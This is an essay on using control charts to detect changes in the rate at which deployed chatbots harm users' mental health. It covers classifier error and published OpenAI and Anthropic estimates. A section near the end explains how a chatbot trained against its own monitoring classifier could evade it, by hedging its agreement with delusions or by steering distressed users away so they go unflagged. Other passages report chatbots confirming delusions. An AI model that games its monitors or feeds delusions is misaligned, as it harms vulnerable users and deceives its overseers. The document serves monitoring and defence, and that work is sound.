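# Control charts for detecting drift in the rate of psychological harm from deployed chatbots

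## What a control chart does, and which harm rates it could watch

A control chart is a graph of a measurement over time, with a centre line at the average and outer lines above and below it that mark the measurement's usual range. A point beyond an outer line is a signal to look for a cause. Engineers devised the method for telephone factories in the 1920s, and hospitals later used it to monitor death rates. A chatbot's operator could use it by plotting a weekly estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. Whether the chart would detect a lasting change in psychological harm depends partly on which quantity the operator plots.

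Much of the public argument about chatbots and mental health concerns single incidents, such as a death or a lawsuit. A rate is the share of users to whom something happens in a given period, and it can double without any case reaching a newspaper. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reported both an incident and a rate. The family of an American high school student had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT guided the teenager to suicide, and OpenAI had estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An investigation of the lawsuit could establish what ChatGPT wrote to one teenager, but not whether the number of users showing those signs had risen from, say, 400,000 a few months earlier.

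The best-known example of a rate that nobody was watching is the death rate among patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor. A court convicted him of murdering 15 patients, but he probably murdered more than 200. Deaths of elderly patients are ordinary in general practice, so a single one gives little reason for suspicion, but Shipman's yearly totals were unusually high. According to Thomas, in *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, about 10 more of his patients died each year than expected in the early 1990s, and nearly 40 more in 1998. Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues (2001), in *Shewharts Forgotten Lessons*, plotted the death rates of his women patients aged 65 and over on a control chart, and found them outside the chart's limits in 1993 and in every year from 1995 to 1998.

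Both analyses came after the conviction, when everyone knew where to look. The alarm in the study that Thomas describes also went off for 11 other doctors. The researchers thought these were almost certainly false alarms, which a nearby cancer hospice or poor records might explain. Stafford Hospital is better evidence, because the warning there came in time to be useful. England has run monthly statistical alerts on hospital deaths since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that they played a critical part in triggering the first investigation at Stafford, which uncovered severe failings in emergency care.

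### Two kinds of variation

Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked for the Bell telephone system, invented the control chart. He worked first at Bell's manufacturer, Western Electric, and from 1925 at Bell Laboratories. Around 1920, according to a biography in the MacTutor archive of the history of mathematics, Western Electric learned that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct departures from the average can make the output more variable. If a machine's errors are independent of one another, and a worker responds to each error by moving the setting the same distance the other way, the next item carries its own error plus the reverse of the last one. This doubles the variance (the average squared distance from the target).

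So the company needed a rule for when to leave the machine alone. *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates Shewhart's answer to a memorandum of 16 May 1924 that included a sketch of a modern control chart. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reprints the text, in which Shewhart proposed plotting a rate, the percentage of defective apparatus.

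Mohammed and colleagues explain the idea with signatures. Five signatures written by one person under the same conditions all differ a little, and it would be silly to ask what went wrong with the worst one. A sixth, forged by a co-author, clearly comes from a different process. The differences among the five are common-cause variation, the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process. The forgery is special-cause variation, which has a particular cause that someone can find and deal with. Reducing common-cause variation requires changing the whole process, which here is the way the person writes.

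The boundary between chance causes and assignable causes is partly economic. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, called a cause "assignable" only if finding it by experiment costs no more than finding it is worth, and noted that whether a cause meets that test can change from one day to the next.

In a chatbot service, a small rise in the number of distressed users may be due only to which users were sampled that week, but a rise that begins on the day of a new model version may have a cause worth finding. An operator who treats chance variation as a real change repeats Western Electric's mistake. The operator's engineers rewrite the safety instructions after every bad week, then credit the rewrite when the next week is better by chance. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real change as noise. No rule eliminates both mistakes, and guarding more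 strictly against one generally makes the other more common.

Much of the information in a control chart is in the time order of its points. Shewhart took 204 measurements of the electrical resistance of insulating material and averaged them in fours, in the order of manufacture. Some averages fell outside the limits, and further research found causes for them. When he shuffled the same 204 numbers and averaged them again, every average fell inside the limits. An operator that pools a year of conversations into one annual figure also discards the order of its data.

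### Limits, baseline and live monitoring

A hypothetical chatbot service samples 200,000 of its users each week. Of these, 140 people (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania, but the service cannot observe this number directly. It uses a classifier, a program that reads conversations and flags the ones that seem to contain such signs. Because the classifier flags some users wrongly and misses others, it flags 312 people, a flagged rate of 0.156%. The service plots the flagged rate as one point each week.

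The centre line sits at the average of the plotted points while the process is stable. The control limits usually sit three standard deviations either side of it, where the standard deviation measures how far the weekly points typically fall from their average:

upper limit = average + 3 × standard deviation

lower limit = average − 3 × standard deviation

Everything in these formulas comes from the past behaviour of the process. Nobody's opinion about how much distress is too much enters into them.

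Statisticians divide control charting into a baseline period (Phase I) and live monitoring (Phase II). In the baseline period, according to *Plotting basic control charts* (Mohammed, 2008), analysts use historical data to check whether the process was stable, find special causes, and estimate the average and the spread. In live monitoring, they compare each new point with those estimates. Shewhart's rule of thumb was that an engineer should hardly ever assume stability before seeing at least 25 consecutive samples of four inside the limits. He reported that assignable causes were always present in the early stages of his own attempts at control.

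Phase I is somewhat circular. *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring* (Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues, 2014) points out that an analyst needs a model of the process to judge whether it is stable, and needs a stable process to fit the model. The paper offers practical advice, starting with plotting the data, but no clear solution. Once the baseline exists, the analyst can at least keep the two phases separate. *Phase I and Phase II*, part of the documentation for the charting program shewhartr, warns that recalculating the limits at every run lets a slowly growing shift move the limits with it, so the alarm never goes off. In the invented service, the flagged rate could then rise a little each month without triggering an alarm.

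### How often a stable process sets off the alarm

Even when nothing has changed, a point will sometimes land outside the limits. For points that follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), NIST's *What are Control Charts?* gives the chance of landing above the upper limit as 0.00135. The chance of landing below the lower limit is the same, so the total is 0.0027, or 0.27%.

If α is that total and the points are independent, the chance that the first false alarm comes at exactly the k-th point is (1 − α)^(k−1) × α, since k − 1 points must fall inside the limits before one falls outside. The average of k is 1/α. This is the average run length of a stable process, the expected number of points until the first false alarm. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* (statistical process control) calculates it as 1/0.0027, or about 370. With one point a week, 370 points take about seven years.

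Seven years is the average wait for a false alarm, but the waits vary a lot. The chance of at least one false alarm within a given year of 52 points is about 13%, and half of all waits end within five years. An operator who kept 20 independent charts, for different countries or age groups, would see a false alarm on one of them about every 19 weeks. Narrowing the limits to two standard deviations also makes false alarms more frequent, with about one every 22 weeks on a single weekly chart. Mohammed and colleagues advise against such limits in health care, where the person nearest to a failure tends to get the blame.

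The normal curve is an assumption. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, note that without it the only guarantee is that at most about 11% of a stable process's points fall outside the limits. In the worst case, a weekly chart would give a false alarm about every nine weeks. For counts of rare events, the false alarm rate falls between this worst case and the normal-curve rate. The usual model for rare independent events is the Poisson distribution. For a Poisson count averaging 0.8 per period, NIST puts the chance of exceeding the upper limit at 0.009. A chart of weekly deaths at that average would give a false alarm about every two years. It could never signal an improvement through its lower limit, because that limit is zero and counts can't be negative.

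Run length also measures how slowly the chart reacts to a real change. If the flagged rate jumps by three standard deviations, the new average lies on the upper limit, so half the points land above it and the chart signals after two weeks on average. Smaller shifts take longer to detect, sometimes much longer.

### Stable and still unacceptable

A tolerance is a bound that people choose to suit their needs. Suppose a customer will accept steel shafts between 9.98 and 10.02 millimetres in diameter. A machine makes shafts that average 10.01 millimetres with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the control limits for single shafts are 9.98 and 10.04. The machine is stable, and a chart of its diameters signals only by chance, about once in 370 shafts. Yet about 16% of the shafts fall outside the tolerance, nearly all of them too thick.

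Looking for a special cause of any one bad shaft would waste time, because the same process makes the good shafts and the bad ones. The factory has to change the process. Resetting the average to 10.00 would cut the rejects to just under 5%, and cutting them further would take a more precise machine.

Shewhart saw tolerance limits as a way to judge product already made, and control limits as a way to direct attention to the process so that future product would vary less. He expected control limits to usually lie inside the tolerances. An acceptable part can therefore still be a reason to inspect the machine, which is the reverse of the shaft example.

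The difference between a stable rate and a tolerable one matters more for a chatbot than for shafts. If 140 people in the invented service's sample show signs of psychosis or mania every week for three years, the chart of the flagged rate will raise no alarm, because the rate has not changed much. People must decide whether 140 is tolerable, and the rate's past variation doesn't help them do that.

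### Three quantities called "harm rate"

Zwetsloot and colleagues place a stage called Phase 0 before the baseline, in which the people running the process decide what to measure and check that they can measure it. This stage is unusually hard for psychological harm because "harm rate" can refer to at least three quantities.

One rate a control chart could watch is the distress rate, the share of users who show signs of distress or illness. It can be estimated imperfectly from transcripts, since people write about how they feel. The operator has only loose control over it, because season, news and the mix of people who sign up all affect it, and the chatbot may too. Distressed people also seek chatbots out. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that most young people use them for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious. The distress rate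 could therefore rise for a chatbot with a reputation for listening well, even if the chatbot hasn't hurt anyone.

The bad-response rate is the share of distressed users, or of their conversations, that the chatbot answers badly, for example by agreeing with a delusion. The operator has the most control over this rate because it chooses the model, the instructions and the safeguards. Transcripts show the responses in full, though someone has to define "badly". Outsiders can measure something similar without access to these transcripts. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers, and found that some protections worked and others had got worse. Such a test measures how the product behaves, but not how its users fare or how often real users write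 such prompts.

The caused-harm rate is the share of users who are worse off than they would have been without the chatbot, which is what most people mean by harm. The operator influences this rate through the chatbot's responses and design but cannot measure it from transcripts, because a person who stops writing may have recovered, gone into hospital or lost interest. Even a full medical history would not show what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot. Estimating that requires a comparison with similar people who did not use one.

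The distress rate and the bad-response rate fit together by simple multiplication:

share of all users answered badly = distress rate × share of distressed users answered badly

If distress doubles while the chatbot's failure rate halves, their product stays the same, so a chart of the product alone would miss both changes. It would be better to plot the two factors separately. The formula also leaves out harm that the chatbot causes, which can change while both factors stay the same. A chatbot might keep the same 140 people ill for longer, or make their illness worse, without increasing the number of people who are ill.

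In my reading of the engineering literature's priorities, the bad-response rate is the most natural of these quantities for a control chart because it measures the process that the operator runs.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, makes a related case for treating deployed language models as a problem of statistical process control, where the aim is to detect changes in the system's behaviour rather than to judge a single answer. Xie lists users and their prompts, as well as the model, among the things that can shift, so even a bad-response rate can change because people have begun to bring harder problems to the same chatbot.

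### Per user, per conversation or per message

Each of these rates also needs a unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show signs of possible psychosis or mania. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how much those users write.

The rate per message can also change while the rate per user stays the same. If every user of the invented service began to send twice as many messages about recipes and homework, the share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania would halve, but the share of users would stay at 0.07%. If instead the same 140 people wrote twice as many messages with those signs, the message rate would nearly double and the user rate would still not change. A rate per conversation also depends on when people open a new chat, so a redesign that encouraged them to continue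 old ones would suddenly change the denominator.

Counting users suits the distress rate, because it is people who become ill and a few heavy users cannot dominate the total. It also allows for signs that no single message contains, since OpenAI has written that signals of risk can be subtle, spread across messages, or clear only over time. For the bad-response rate, counting conversations works better, because a reply that looks harmless alone may be a bad one after twenty messages of escalating delusion.

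The unit also includes the length of the period. If 0.07% of a fixed group of users show signs each week, the rate over four weeks depends on whether they are the same people. It is still 0.07% if the same people show signs every week, but 0.28% if different people do. A weekly chart would look the same in both cases, even though the second involves four times as many people, each unwell for a short time, rather than a small group with a lasting illness.

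## Turning conversations into a measured rate

The invented service's flagged rate of 0.156% depends on how it draws its sample, how it defines a sign of psychosis or mania, how its classifier applies that definition, and how people check the results. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the users stay the same.

### From a sample of users to a percentage

The system can count only what its written definition, or taxonomy, covers. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI did not see the scale of disturbing conversations on ChatGPT in early 2025. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Those categories do not cover a conversation in which the chatbot offers to help someone talk to spirits.

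A usable taxonomy also settles hard cases in advance. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of the chatbot Claude by researchers at its maker Anthropic and elsewhere, includes its full taxonomy. One scale rates a conversation's "reality distortion potential", its potential to leave the user with false beliefs, as none, mild, moderate or severe. Telling a user who blames 5G towers for COVID that "there's been a lot of debate" is mild. Repeatedly supporting a cancer patient who wants coffee enemas instead of chemotherapy is moderate. Confirming for forty messages that a user's dead mother is sending financial advice is severe. Role-play that the user knows is fiction does not count, and neither does astrology used as a prompt for reflection, but a birth chart offered as a reason to refuse medication does. The researchers set these boundaries by having a language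 model make up examples and ask a researcher to judge each one. Another researcher might have set different boundaries and got a different rate from the same conversations.

The classifier is now often a language model given the taxonomy as instructions. Its errors are measured by its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity, the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged.

Specificity is lower per user than per conversation, and it falls as people use the chatbot more. Suppose a classifier reads each conversation separately and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, and the operator counts a user as flagged if any of their conversations that week is flagged. A healthy user with ten conversations a week then has about a 0.1% chance of a false flag. At fifteen conversations a week, the chance rises to about 0.15%. The flagged rate therefore goes up even though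 nobody has become ill and the classifier hasn't changed.

### OpenAI's estimates

In October 2025 OpenAI published rates for three kinds of trouble, together with estimates of how much a model update had improved ChatGPT's responses.

| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired responses in live use | Fall in undesired responses as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
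| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% |

The figures in the table differ in what they cover and in their baselines. For suicide, the user rate covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. In the first row, the two falls cover challenging mental health conversations in general. The falls in live use are relative to the August 2025 version of GPT-5, whereas the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations.

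Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted each 0.15% figure to 1.2 million people, using OpenAI's count of more than 800 million weekly users. Adding the three groups would overstate the total because some users belong to more than one.

OpenAI reported that the rate of bad responses in live use fell by 65% to 80%, but it did not publish the rate itself. A 65% fall could mean that bad responses went from 20 in 100 difficult conversations to 7, or from 2 to 0.7. OpenAI did publish absolute scores from automated tests, where compliance with its desired behaviour in mental health conversations rose from 27% to 92%. But it chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

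Clinicians who judged whether a response was desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If about half the responses were desirable, chance agreement would be about 50%, so the clinicians were roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Chance agreement is much higher for a rare sign. Two people who each flagged a random 0.07% of users would agree on about 99.9% of users, nearly always because neither had flagged the person, so high percentage agreement on a rare sign is not evidence that anyone can recognise it.

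OpenAI also warned that later measurements might not be directly comparable with earlier ones because its taxonomies and tools would evolve, and that small differences in method can significantly change the reported numbers for such rare events. The warning is reasonable, but a control chart needs points that are all measured the same way. If OpenAI had reported a rate of 0.10% a year later, readers could not have told whether more users were ill or the taxonomy had become broader.

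Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months or a year. In October 2026 OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (Geo News, 2026) gives figures for use but not for distress. Teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. An operator could chart any of these figures, but a teenager may be in crisis and still use the chatbot for only ten minutes.

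### Anthropic's sample of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied their scales to 1,499,397 conversations, randomly sampled from consumer use of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these on the full scales and found severe reality distortion potential in about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of the whole sample.

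That is close to OpenAI's 0.07%, but only by coincidence. OpenAI estimated how many users showed signs of illness in a week, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude did something like confirm a delusion, whether or not the user was ill. Their figure is closer to a bad-response rate, with all conversations as the denominator.

With so many conversations, the error from random sampling is small, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.072% to 0.080%. The interval does not cover mistakes by the classifier, and there is much less evidence about those. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The researchers had included many conversations that an earlier classifier had labeled severe, which was sensible because a random 50 would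 probably have contained no severe cases.

Agreement within one level is the wrong test for the published 0.076% rate, which depends entirely on where the model separates "moderate" from "severe". If a person rates a conversation "moderate" and the model rates it "severe", the pair counts as agreeing, but the model's rating still adds a conversation to the severe total.

Fifty conversations are also far too few to measure a false positive rate as small as 1%. Claude Opus 4.5 rated about 110,000 conversations and called about 1% of them severe, so a 1% false positive rate could account for all of its severe ratings. Even if all 50 conversations had been non-severe and the model had rated every one correctly, its true false positive rate could plausibly have been as high as 6%.

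The low flagged rate is somewhat reassuring because it limits the number of false positives. At most 0.076% of all conversations were wrongly called severe, so the two-stage system has a specificity of at least 99.92%. That would be true even if all 1,140 flags were wrong. I don't think they were, because the model tracked the human ratings closely overall, but the validation doesn't show whether 30% or 90% of the flags were correct.

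The first stage also loses some cases. When the researchers ran both stages on 5,000 other conversations, the small model would have discarded 12% of those that the large model rated moderate or severe on any scale. That figure excludes cases that both models overlook. Sharma and colleagues caution against reading their results as high-precision estimates. The results are good evidence that such conversations occur but are rare, but they would be weak evidence that the rate had moved from 0.076% to 0.09%.

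### When the classifier changes and the users do not

The invented service's classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. It correctly flags 112 of the 140 users who show signs of psychosis or mania, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 199,860 users, or about 200 people. So only about 36% of its 312 flags are correct.

OpenAI describes the same difficulty in a footnote, comparing its system to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

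Two quite different events could then happen to the invented service:

| | True cases | True flags | False flags | Total flags | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual week | 140 | 112 | 200 | 312 | 0.156% | 36% |
| Specificity slips to 99.85% | 140 | 112 | 300 | 412 | 0.206% | 27% |
| True cases double | 280 | 224 | 200 | 424 | 0.212% | 53% |

A drop in specificity of a twentieth of a percentage point produces almost the same total as a doubling of serious mental illness. The two totals differ by 12 people, and chance alone typically moves a count of this size by about 20 from week to week. Specificity can drop this much without any fault in the software. An increase from ten conversations a week to fifteen would be enough, as in the earlier example, and so might a fashion for writing fiction about characters who hear voices.

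False flags also make real changes look smaller. When true cases double, the flagged rate rises by only 36%, because the number of false flags stays at 200. A drop in sensitivity can even hide the increase completely. If true cases doubled while sensitivity fell to 40%, the classifier would still flag 112 real cases and 200 healthy people.

Yet the two events are easy to tell apart in the last column. If clinicians read 100 randomly chosen flagged users' conversations, they should find about 27 true cases after a drop in specificity and about 53 after a doubling of illness. Random sampling would usually move either number by about 5. If clinicians got a quarter of their verdicts wrong, the expected numbers would be 39 and 51, but they could still tell the two events apart by reading all 400 or so flags. Clinician review is probably the most useful single check for a service that already knows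 its flagged rate has risen, and it takes a few days of reading.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If an operator knows its classifier's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one. The flagged rate is the sum of true and false flags:

flagged = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

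true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented service, the numerator is 0.00156 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.00056, and the denominator is 0.8 + 0.999 − 1 = 0.799. Their ratio is 0.0007, or 0.07%, which is the correct rate.

The formula gives the right answer here because the values for sensitivity and specificity are right. Suppose specificity falls to 99.85% but the operator keeps using 99.9%. The formula then converts the flagged rate of 0.206% into an estimated true rate of 0.133%. The flagged rate has risen by about a third and the corrected rate has nearly doubled, even though no more users are ill. If the operator had instead started with too low an estimate of specificity, such as 99.8%, the formula would have given a negative number of ill users.

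So how well can an operator know its specificity? Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate when people have labelled a limited number of examples:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁ ] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

Here p is the flagged rate among n users, θ is the corrected rate, s₀ is specificity, and s₁ is sensitivity. The number of labelled non-cases is m₀ and the number of labelled true cases is m₁. The three terms in the square brackets are the uncertainties from the weekly sample, the specificity and the sensitivity.

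For the invented service, the weekly sample alone gives a standard error of 0.011 percentage points. If clinicians have labelled 10,000 non-cases, uncertainty about specificity contributes another 0.04 points, more than half of the 0.07% the service is trying to measure. Reducing that contribution to 0.011 points would take almost 130,000 labelled non-cases. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters far less, and 100 labelled true cases would be plenty, though finding them by reading randomly chosen users' conversations would take about 143,000 users.

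The labels would also need to be almost perfect. If a clinician wrongly judged one healthy user in 200 to be ill, a random sample of 10,000 users would yield about 50 false positives and 7 real cases. Lee and colleagues assume the human labels are correct, which is reasonable for the more evenly balanced questions they had in mind. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled items are enough to estimate the rate to within an interval ten percentage points wide.

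A cheaper route uses the flags themselves:

true rate = flagged rate × share of flags that are true / sensitivity

Multiplying the 312 flags by the 36% that are true, then dividing by the sensitivity of 80%, again gives 140 people. This method doesn't require specificity, and clinicians need to read only the flagged users' conversations. If the sensitivity is wrong, the estimate will still be wrong by the same factor.

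Low sensitivity can also make a low flagged rate hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined AI judges that monitor agents handling transactions. One set of conversations produced no flags, and the paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero is uninformative when the judge misses most defects. I think that is too strong for a large sample with a known sensitivity. A classifier that caught only one case in five would still be expected to flag 28 of the invented service's 140 cases, so zero flags would be evidence that there were fewer than 140. The conclusion does hold when the sensitivity is a rough guess, as it was in the paper, because the one-in-five figure counted kinds of defect rather than individual turns of conversation. The paper also treats any rate from such a judge as an undercount, but in the invented service false flags push the flagged rate to more than twice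 the true rate.

The correction also assumes that the classifier's error rates stay the same, which may not hold, particularly after a product update. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether an AI judge makes the same mistakes when it grades different models. The test measured judge quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and is the denominator in the correction formula. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Reusing one set of error rates for both models can then lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the worse model is better. The test used exam questions rather than conversations involving delusions, but a classifier tested on conversations with the old chatbot may likewise make different mistakes on conversations with the new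 one.

Fiedler recommends checking J, and how much it differs between models, before trusting a correction, but this check is too coarse for rare signs. The drop in performance that mimics a doubling of illness lowers the hypothetical classifier's J only from 0.799 to 0.7985, and no realistic set of labelled examples would reveal a change that small.

If the service puts the same two constants into the correction formula every week, the points and control limits all move in the same way, so the corrected chart signals in exactly the same weeks as the uncorrected one. Correction helps people judge how large the problem is, but the alarms are meaningful only if the error rates stay steady.

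### Keeping the measurement steady

The simplest safeguard is to freeze the classifier, which means keeping the taxonomy, the underlying model, the wording of its instructions, the threshold for a flag and the sampling method unchanged. Improving any of these can lower the measured rate even if users' health hasn't improved.

Suppose the invented service considered a better classifier, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99.95%. It would flag 119 true cases and 100 healthy users, 219 in total. If the service switched to it, the flagged rate would fall by about 30% that week, even though the same 140 people were ill. To keep this false drop off the chart, the service can run the new classifier over the stored samples from past weeks and redraw the whole chart. Both classifiers will then have been applied to the same conversations, so any difference between their totals comes from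 the change of classifier.

Fiedler notes that engineering guidance already recommends running a new judge on the same human-labelled examples as the old one. This is worth doing, but it can't replace re-scoring. A set of 5,000 healthy users would produce about 5 false flags at a specificity of 99.9% and between 7 and 8 at 99.85%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In the full weekly sample, the difference would be 100 false flags.

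Re-scoring requires keeping old conversations, which are among the most private records a company can hold. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited period, so when Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time, they used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The rate in those conversations rose during 2025, for reasons they could not establish. An operator that deletes conversations after a month could run the old and new classifiers side by side for several months before switching.

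The classifier's error rates can change even if the program is frozen, because users pick up new slang and a new chatbot may write in a style unfamiliar to the classifier. Regular human labelling helps guard against this drift. Each week, clinicians could read conversations from a random sample of a hundred flagged users and from a smaller number whom the classifier almost flagged. Newer "prediction-powered" methods combine a few such labels with the classifier's many labels. Where clinicians disagree, a second or third opinion is better than treating the first as the truth.

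An inexpensive way to look for missed cases is to plant conversations that contain the signs and see how the system responds. The Youth AI Safety Institute did something like this with ChatGPT's alerts to parents. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. According to Geo News, OpenAI replied that linking accounts and activating alerts can take hours, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

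The test covered alerts rather than rate estimation, but the method suits both. A dozen planted cases can expose a very poor detector, because a detector with 80% sensitivity would almost never miss all twelve. Passing the test is weaker evidence that a detector works, because testers write explicit statements, while a person who is slowly losing touch with reality may never write one.

### Training against the classifier

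A flagged rate can also fall because the chatbot has learned to avoid being flagged. OpenAI uses its taxonomies, which clinicians helped write, both to teach the model how to respond and to track its performance before and after release. Using the same definitions for both is reasonable, but the risk grows when the same classifier also supplies the training signal, because training then rewards any reply the classifier passes, including those it passes by mistake.

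A simple selection procedure shows how strong this effect can be. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 test prompts, and a second model graded whether each reply was harmful to the user's independence. If the grader had passed any of the replies to a prompt, one of their comparison rules always picked one of those. If all 32 replies to a prompt were bad, and the grader wrongly passed 5% of bad replies, independently of one another, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The failure rate measured by the same grader on such prompts would fall from 95% for single replies to 19%, even though every reply that reached a user would still be bad.

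Training changes the model's weights instead of choosing among finished replies, but it can exploit the same kind of mistake. For example, the scale for reality distortion rates hedged agreement as less severe than confident agreement. A chatbot trained to avoid "severe" ratings might stop telling a user that the neighbours are definitely spying and start saying that the pattern is interesting and worth watching. The count of severe conversations would fall, but the user might still believe that the neighbours are spying.

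Training can also hide distress from the classifier. Suppose the invented service's chatbot learned to change the subject at the first strange remark, so that many ill users no longer wrote enough for the classifier to detect them. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%, the classifier would flag 56 true cases and 200 healthy users, and the flagged rate would drop from 0.156% to 0.128%. Correcting that rate with the old sensitivity would suggest that illness had halved, even though all 140 people would still be ill.

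OpenAI's results contain a gap that such training could produce. In its automated tests on mental health conversations, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%, while clinicians found a reduction of 39%. However, the automated comparison was with an earlier GPT-5 and the clinicians' was with GPT-4o, so the gap does not prove that training caused it. A fair test would give the automated graders and the clinicians the same replies from the same two models, without telling the clinicians which model wrote each reply.

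An operator can reduce the risk by keeping the monitoring classifier away from the people who train the chatbot, and by building the training signal from a different model and different examples. Human labelling is again a check, as long as clinicians also read unflagged conversations, where the hidden failures would be. User ratings are a poor substitute for clinicians' labels. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, so a chatbot could become more popular while misleading more of its users.

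## Calculating control limits for a rare event among very many users

To draw control limits, an operator needs to know how much the flagged rate varies from week to week when nothing has changed. The operator can use probability theory to estimate this from the average rate and the sample size alone. The estimate is a reasonable start for the invented service, which samples 200,000 users a week, but it is badly wrong for a service that checks hundreds of millions of users.

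### The p-chart

The standard chart for a percentage is the p-chart, where p is the proportion. The classifier either flags a sampled user or doesn't. If the chance of a flag is p, this yes-or-no result has a variance of p(1 − p). The average over n independent users has a variance n times smaller, and its square root is the standard deviation of the weekly rate. The control limits are therefore:

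limits = p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

For the invented service, p is 0.00156 and n is 200,000, so one standard deviation is 0.0088 percentage points. The control limits are three standard deviations (0.0265 points) below and above p, at 0.130% and 0.182%. On average, 312 users are flagged, and the chart signals at 365 or more, or at 259 or fewer. For any rare event, the standard deviation of the count can be approximated by the square root of the average count, and the square root of 312 is about 17.7.

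These limits are already quite wide. It takes about 53 extra flags to reach the upper limit. With a sensitivity of 80%, that means about 66 more people with signs of psychosis or mania, 47% above the usual 140.

The limits should change with the sample size. If the service sampled only 100,000 users in a holiday week, that week's limits would be 0.119% and 0.193%. *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026) shows how ignoring sample size can mislead an analyst. On an ordinary chart of average blood glucose at a clinic for children with diabetes, April 2020 looked like a special cause. Few children had come in that month, the first of Denmark's COVID lockdown, so the average was less precise than usual. Once the limits reflected the number of children, the point fell inside them.

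### Patterns inside the limits

A series of points can look suspicious even if none crosses a limit. Engineers still use four rules for such patterns that Western Electric published in 1956. The table applies them to the upper half of the invented service's chart, and the same rules apply below the centre line.

| Rule | Weekly flags in the invented service |
|---|---|
| One point beyond three standard deviations | 365 or more |
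| Two of three successive points beyond two standard deviations | 348 or more in two of three weeks |
| Four of five successive points beyond one standard deviation | 330 or more in four of five weeks |
| Eight successive points on one side of the centre line | More than 312 for eight weeks |

Weekly counts of 331, 338, 325, 334 and 341 flags would each be well inside the limits, but together they would set off the four-of-five rule.

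The extra rules cause more false alarms. According to NIST, using all four rules shortens the average wait for a false alarm from 371 points to about 92, or from about seven years to 21 months on a weekly chart. NIST adds that some users of control charts respond to the extra rules with less effort than to a point outside the limits. The invented service could do the same by having clinicians read the conversations of a hundred flagged users after a suspicious run, and starting a full investigation only after a point beyond a limit.

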